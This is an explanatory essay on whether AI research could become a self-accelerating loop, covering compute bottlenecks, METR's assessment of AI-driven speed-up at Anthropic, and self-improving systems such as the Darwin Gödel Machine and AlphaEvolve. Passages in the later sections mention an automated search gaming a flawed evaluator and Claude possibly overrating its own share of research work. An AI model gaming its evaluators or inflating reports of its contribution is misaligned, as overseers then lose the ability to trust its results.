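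In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. Human engineers had been doubling computer speeds about every two years. If AI took over their work, each doubling would make the AI engineers think twice as fast, so they would need only half as long for the next. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 4 years.

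If no doubling could take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first four doublings would still take 3.75 years and make computers 16 times as fast. Every later doubling would take three months, so growth would be exponential instead of explosive, though still 16-fold a year. Computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start by the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's series becomes infinite, and 512 times as fast a year later.

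Ord thinks it very likely that each turn of the loop has some minimum length. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so those gains would probably run out. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with progress at the human pace, speed up as AI shortened the turns, settle into much faster exponential growth when the turns could get no shorter, and then level off.

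His result limits how a loop can run away, but doesn't show that it can't. Growth doesn't have to approach infinity to be a runaway, and a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. The theorem also doesn't establish the minimum length of a turn or how much each turn would achieve.

Ord also raises two problems with measuring a loop. First, a total elasticity above 1 today is only limited evidence about what will happen later, because whether growth reaches a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future course of the curve. Second, whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

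### The dispute over bottlenecks

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments require chips. A much larger automated workforce might therefore spend most of its time waiting for chips.

Economists often describe such a situation with this formula:

pace of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments, L is the intellectual labour of people or AI, and both start at 1. The result depends on ρ (rho), which measures how well compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting value. That limit is about 6 times the starting pace for a ρ of −0.4 and 32 times for a ρ of −0.2. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

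Epoch AI has used this formula to argue that a software explosion could end early. It cited an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make AI software progress only about six times as fast as today, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives several reasons to doubt that number. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varies by a factor of about two, but an AI explosion might raise that ratio by a factor of thousands or more. Their data cover extra workers, but not workers who become smarter or think faster. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero,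 perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that chips matter because they make experiments possible, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A skeptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This makes it unlikely that a shortage of large experiments would stop progress entirely, but it is weaker evidence that a shortage wouldn't slow progress. Companies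 were also hiring many more researchers and buying many more chips during those years, and we don't know how fast algorithms would have improved if large experiments had been plentiful.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips would barely affect the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improves within a year, on the same hardware, by the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect the software loop to slow down eventually. They think an explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years' worth.

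Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the answer from AI companies instead of factories. They fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, compute and labour were substitutes, which means that plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In a version that took account of the growing size of leading models, they were complements, and chips could become a hard limit. The results differ on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, which is also where Davidson and the skeptic disagree, and data from four companies over eleven years can't settle the question.

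Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be a much better test, but expensive. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Compute for full-scale training could be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that algorithms for a model's main training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some improvements help only at a larger scale, past progress in algorithms depended partly on companies building larger models, and a loop with a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

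The evidence on whether a shortage of data would slow AI progress is also mixed. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really improvement in data. If so, a shortage of good data could hold back models no matter how much the algorithms improved. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of existing data. AI systems may also be able to make some of the data they need, such as new practice problems with checkable answers. Cleaning up existing text, however, probably gives only a one-time boost.

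Human judgement could be a bottleneck if AI can do most research tasks but not all. If people's tasks take up a tenth of a project's time and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes only ten times faster, however many copies of the AI are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of improvement that Jones's equation combines. Efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A loop that improved only efficiency could therefore be limited by the speed of its human researchers. The paper's model deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it can't show whether a company that was no longer limited by human researchers would then run short of chips.

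The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that standard models allow progress at any speed, given enough researchers. His example is a robot factory that cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify, install and test changes in sequence. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, both within training runs and between experiments. A million AI researchers would also need a million different useful things to do, and finding these is harder if the researchers are copies with the same biases.

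Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this limit, and AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share results immediately. Trammell finds that the standard conclusions hold if these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once but does not keep raising it. Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents stop helping.

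## How strong is that research loop in 2026?

The research loop is not yet strong enough to keep speeding up by itself, according to the best public estimate. Cunningham and colleagues made that estimate in September 2026 by putting rough numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their results also suggested that the feedback was getting stronger. In November, outside reviewers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between early 2024 and late 2025. The two results are compatible because a company can speed up a great deal while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips.

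### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

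They get this threshold from past growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, and research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has also roughly tripled every year. Tripling the effort has therefore gone together with tripling the efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, three times as much training compute adds about 7 points to a model's score, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms three times as efficient would add the same. If AI had to supply all the growth in research effort, those 7 points would have to triple it, or the next tripling of efficiency would take longer than the last. This works out at roughly 15% per point. (The 15% is a continuous growth rate. Compounded point by point, it is closer to 17%.)

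Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds, so their 9% is a rough estimate. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

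Epoch AI has put recent progress at about 15 points a year. Compounded over a year at that rate, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.6, and a 15% gain per point multiplies it by about 8.1.

On these figures, better algorithms account for only about 7 of the 15 points behind the year's 3.6-fold gain, and larger training runs account for most of the rest. If the company's stock of chips stopped growing, a tripling of efficiency would add 7 points, and at 9% per point research effort would less than double. Each doubling of efficiency would therefore lead to a little under 0.6 of a further doubling. Progress would then slow down, although feedback of that strength would still more than double the eventual effect of every improvement.

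The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and they pair a survey about one model with the score of another. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

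Other workers report smaller gains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, who typically said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

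However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a return of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July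 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Economists can also estimate the return from company budgets. An older study implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI workers. How much this helps research depends on how important AI workers are to it. If a company spends efficiently, economists can infer that from AI workers' share of research spending. The return would reach the 15% threshold only if the cost of running AI made up at least half of that spending. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

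### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving.

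Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

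The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

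METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes doubling the annual gain harder than it sounds. On the earlier figures, larger training runs supply about 8 of the 15 points gained in an ordinary year. If they still supplied 8 in a year that brought 30, better algorithms and data would have to supply the other 22, about three times their usual 7. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and more multi-step tasks.

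METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described early signs that it might soon.

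Employees' own estimates were far higher. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and finishing individual tasks twelve times faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

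METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also says its estimate of the speed-up could be too high, because the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently.

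Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that these removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also gave commercial reasons, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

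METR is more independent of AI companies than a contractor would be, but not completely independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions. It is also not fully separate from the economists who calculated the 9%, since their study's lead author works there.

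### Does this contradict Anthropic's own finding?

Anthropic was more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had also become less sure of this judgment, because its models were starting to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI.

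The September finding is compatible with METR's central estimate, which is for the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is less than double. Most of the evidence also covers less than a year, and AI's share grew during that time, so a lasting twofold effect would be hard to establish.

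METR also had newer data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Three of these had finished training between July and October.

The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic asked how fast research would go with no AI at all, while METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If progress would otherwise have slowed as good ideas ran out, AI's true effect could be more than a doubling, even though METR put progress at nearly twice the old rate.

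METR said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of research at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

The blogger Zvi drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He also noted that the result surprised METR's own team, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These surprises are a good reason to revise forecasts upward, but they are weaker support for extrapolating, since METR could not tell whether the conditions behind the speed-up would last.

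### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published measures of how far they have automated their own research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" covers work that Claude carries out under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to overrate AI's part in a project would affect the result.

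Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped people with the other 74% or ran projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But companies tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining tasks may take longer to automate than the first 26% did.

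OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, based on its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks and counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of rescue work, although one person could supervise many more agents if most interventions were short.

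The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues requires an estimate of how much more research a company gets from a slightly better model, with the same people and chips. Neither measure easily provides that estimate. A company could automate a growing share of its work and still gain less from each new model than from the one before.

### Can AI choose what to try next?

There is much less independent evidence on open-ended research, and it is less favorable to the models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), which Salvaggio cites, tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the problem was specific to Claude, and got similar results. However, the papers' authors knew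 their own questions unusually well and may have judged the agents against their own approach.

Anthropic's internal evidence on research judgement is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison of models' and human researchers' decisions about what to do in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues, because making a better decision at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project well. The models also generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but solved few complex debugging problems.

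Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the trend on OpenAI's real research tasks is flat. General benchmark scores rose steeply over the same period. If Naam is right, models were getting much better at the kinds of problems in benchmarks but not at problems that had delayed actual researchers. This resembles the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term than a broad one.

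A flat trend is weaker evidence that the loop has no effect. Scores on a test of very hard problems can stay flat for several generations of models and then jump, and a model that solves none of the problems may still save researchers time on everything else. Naam also wrote two months before METR published its assessment, and his data come from a different company. Still, the flat trend is a reason to doubt that a rising benchmark average directly measures research ability.

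### More code, faster progress and a self-amplifying loop

In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. People often cite the growth in AI-written code as evidence that AI has started to improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI may also write longer programs than a person would for the same job.

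Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and with every standard economic model he applied, he estimated that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. But he warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. Even if the estimate is correct, it measures how much work researchers get done, and a team doing twice as much work would not find new ideas any faster if those ideas had become twice as hard to find.

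Faster benchmark progress is closer to what matters, but it can have causes other than AI. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed an unusually large jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, quotes Anthropic as saying, after interviewing the staff involved, that they had made the key advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. More training compute probably contributed too. Someone looking only at the scores could easily have mistaken this jump for the start of a runaway loop.

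For the loop to amplify itself, better models must also make progress still faster. METR's assessment is some evidence that they do, because it attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, not a contribution from ordinary growth. It also did not measure what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

A more direct test would keep a research team's staff and compute fixed while upgrading its AI system to each new model. If each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, the feedback would be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. If the doublings sped up at first and then slowed down, AI would have given the team a large boost without starting a runaway.

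## Are today's models and chips too static to sustain a loop?

A research team can work faster by switching to a better AI model, but the old model doesn't turn into the better one, because its weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Some critics therefore think today's AI is the wrong kind of thing to sustain a runaway feedback loop.

The hardware is just as static. Once a chip is made, it cannot grow new wiring or replace a worn-out transistor. Its memory often uses error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the machine can detect and correct a bit that flips by accident. In living things, by contrast, brains change as they learn, tissues repair themselves, and copying errors in DNA supply the random variation that natural selection works on. On this view, an AI system cannot grow, heal or vary, so every improvement has to come from people.

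### Jaeger's argument from biology

Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, gives a much fuller version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that organisms differ from algorithms in three basic ways.

Organisms make themselves, a process Jaeger and others call autopoiesis. A cell's enzymes help make the proteins and membranes that maintain the chemical conditions inside the cell, and the enzymes need those conditions to fold into working shapes. Jaeger argues that this gives even a bacterium a goal of its own, to stay alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from people. A program doesn't have to work to persist. Someone can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it runs.

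Organisms also have no clean division between software and hardware. The genome encodes the enzymes that read and copy it, so the "software" helps build the machine that runs it. Computer engineers keep the two separate so that one chip can run any program.

Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out which problems matter. Algorithms operate in a small world, where people have already defined the problem, the data and what counts as a good answer.

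Jaeger concludes that AI is extremely unlikely to run free of human direction. He accepts that a computer can simulate self-producing processes. But he thinks a program could make its own hardware only if engineers found far more flexible materials, a way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and a design that gave the program its own goals. Some existing chips let software rearrange their circuits, but only within limits that the manufacturer sets.

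Even if Jaeger is right about all this, his argument is mostly against AI as an independent agent. A runaway loop needs each turn to amplify the last, which neutrons in a reactor can do without goals or self-repair. A company can supply the goal by telling its AI systems to improve the next model, and it can buy the hardware. The large world is a bigger problem for the loop, because someone has to decide what "improve" means. Yet Jaeger also says that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, and making training code run faster is one of them.

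The point about random variation is weaker. Error correction stops a chip from changing a program by accident, but software can still generate variation by design. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets the same request ten times may propose ten different changes to a piece of code. A test can then pick out the best one. Error correction then helps by preserving the selected version exactly. In living things, copying errors above a certain rate, called the error threshold, can destroy what selection has achieved.

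### What changes after training

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by the part that changes: the text a model is working with, its stored notes and skills, its weights, or the code around it. A developer can also replace the whole model. The times below are rough.

| What changes | Time for one change | How long it lasts |
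|---|---|---|
| Context, the text the model is working with | Seconds | Until the session ends |
| Stored notes and skills | Seconds to minutes | Until someone deletes them |
| Tools and surrounding code | Minutes to weeks | Until someone replaces them, often across several models |
| Weights, through further training (fine-tuning) | Hours to weeks | As long as people use that version |
| The whole model, through a successor | Months | Its data, code and methods can carry over to later models |

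Suppose an AI agent repairing a program discovers that the tests work only in a certain order. It can use this fact for the rest of the session. If it saves a note, another copy of the model can read it tomorrow. If it writes a tool that runs the tests in the right order, no copy has to think about the problem again. And if the developer fine-tunes the model on thousands of successful repairs, the model may get better at repairing programs it has never seen.

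So everything except the context can accumulate. But notes and tools mostly save a model from repeating work, and a model that can't solve a hard problem may not be able to write or use the notes that would help.

Some recent agents change while they work. *Live-SWE-Agent*, a 2025 system, rewrites its own tools in the middle of a software job, though its network stays the same. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as the first software agent to keep evolving in real time. Other systems do change weights. GENOME, for example, uses an evolutionary search to alter a small set of weights added to a model.

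None of this has yet produced a model that gets steadily better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no deployed system has convincingly done so, and that loops relying on a model's own judgement tend to level off after a few rounds. Models often fail to find errors in their own reasoning unless they get outside feedback, such as a test result. However, some of the main studies behind this conclusion date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be better at correcting themselves.

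### How far can a frozen model improve itself?

The best-known experiment on this is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

They started with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, a fixed program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that had scored well and had few offspring. The chosen agent examined records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

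After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for example, invented more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

To find out how much recursion mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and its improved descendants only took the tests. That version still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so about 19 of the 30 points gained didn't depend on agents getting better at making improvements. Recursion added the other 11. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. A third version, which had no archive and always built on the latest working agent,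 reached only 23.0%, because one bad change could harm every later agent.

The improvements partly carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which they had developed with a different model, raised Claude's score on Polyglot only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of what had improved the Polyglot agent apparently did little to help a stronger model.

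The experiment contradicts the claim that a system with frozen weights cannot improve itself, but it doesn't show that such a system can run away. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They say the frozen model limits what the agents can achieve, and leave retraining it to future work. The agents also couldn't change the tests or the rules for choosing parents.

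Some self-improving systems avoid at least one of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This makes the loop more complete, but a better procedure still depends on whatever model the system has.

### A loop through successive models

The main reply to the objection is that a loop doesn't require any single model to change. One frozen model can help a laboratory build a better frozen model, which can help build a third. Similarly, species evolve even though each animal's genes stay nearly the same throughout its life.

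Google already has a small loop of this kind. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini, the company's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best become starting points for more changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* how Google used the system on the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important piece of code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would previously have needed.

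AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. And it simplified a circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip, by removing unnecessary bits, though other design software independently found the same improvement.

These gains are too small to drive a runaway by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. Matching one year of that progress would take about 110 compounding savings of 1%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

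Google has since made much more use of the system. Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and says that one of its circuit designs is now part of the silicon. The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and the update doesn't estimate how much sooner the next Gemini or the next chip will arrive.

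Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest a more fundamental limit. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build ever more complex ones. The three researchers propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system could cross only if it could form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They see no evidence that today's language models can do this. But whether AI can meet this requirement depends on what counts as the system. A laboratory already has its models' weights, training code and data on file, and an AI agent with access to those files could change them without introspecting. It might not understand how the weights produce the model's behaviour, but human researchers have improved their models without fully understanding that either.

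### Which steps still need people?

To start an AlphaEvolve run, a programmer writes the instructions and supplies a first version of the code and the evaluator that scores later versions (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The system can then propose and test changes by itself.

People also do a lot of work between runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. The researchers typically designed a test environment, started with a small run and checked the results on measurements that the system had not optimized. They then had to find out why those results were worse than the official scores, start a larger run and fix whatever was slowing it down.

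An automatic search optimizes for whatever the evaluator measures, even where the evaluator is wrong. If nobody noticed the gap between the two sets of results, the scores could keep rising while the probes got no better at their job. Jaeger's distinction between large and small worlds applies most strongly here, because the search happens in a small world that people have to define and repair.

This limit may not be permanent. AI systems can write tests too, and one that became good at noticing misleading scores could take over much of this work. For now, people choose the goals, check many of the results, and run the power stations and factories that supply the computers.

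### Can AI learn from its own output?

Successive models could also form a loop through their training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says AI is plausibly already helping create better training data for the next generation of models. But if each model learns from the previous one's output, errors may build up, as they do when someone photocopies a photocopy.

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse well known in 2024. In model collapse, models gradually lose information about the original data over successive generations. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their basic setup, in which each model trains on data that earlier models produced.

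In many of the early experiments, each new batch of AI-made data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with keeping all of it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a new model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse with every generation, and by the eighth generation one was producing words like "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the models did as well as before or slightly better.

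They also analysed a much simpler statistical model, which shows why keeping the original data helps. If the first generation has one unit of error and new data always replaces old data, every generation adds another unit, and the tenth has 10. If the data accumulates instead, the second generation adds at most 1/4 of a unit, the third 1/9 and the fourth 1/16. These additions shrink so quickly that the total is at most about 1.55 after ten generations and never passes 1.65, even though the original data becomes a smaller share of the whole.

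This protection has limits. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. The language models were tiny by today's standards, with at most 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

Later findings are mixed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and AI-made data, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if there is too little fresh real data.

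Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model to have avoided collapse if its errors stay below some ceiling. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of AI-made data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model. Both can be true, since a model could stop getting worse without getting better. A runaway loop needs models to keep improving, so keeping errors below a ceiling isn't enough.

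But these experiments mostly leave out selection, the most important step in a research loop. The models in Gerstgrasser's experiment learned from every story, good or bad. Companies can instead train models only on answers that pass a test, as they already do for code and mathematics. The test adds information the model lacked about which of its answers were right. Model collapse is therefore a strong objection to a loop that trains on unchecked output, but a much weaker one where a reliable check exists. Many important research questions don't have such a check.

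### Which form of the objection survives?

Individual models and chips are static, but a system made of them can still change if something keeps replacing them, and AI companies do this all the time. A finished model on a disk will never run away, and a chip will never redesign itself, but AlphaEvolve has helped to train later models and design later chips. The code around a model can also change while the model stays the same, as it did when the Darwin Gödel Machine improved that code.

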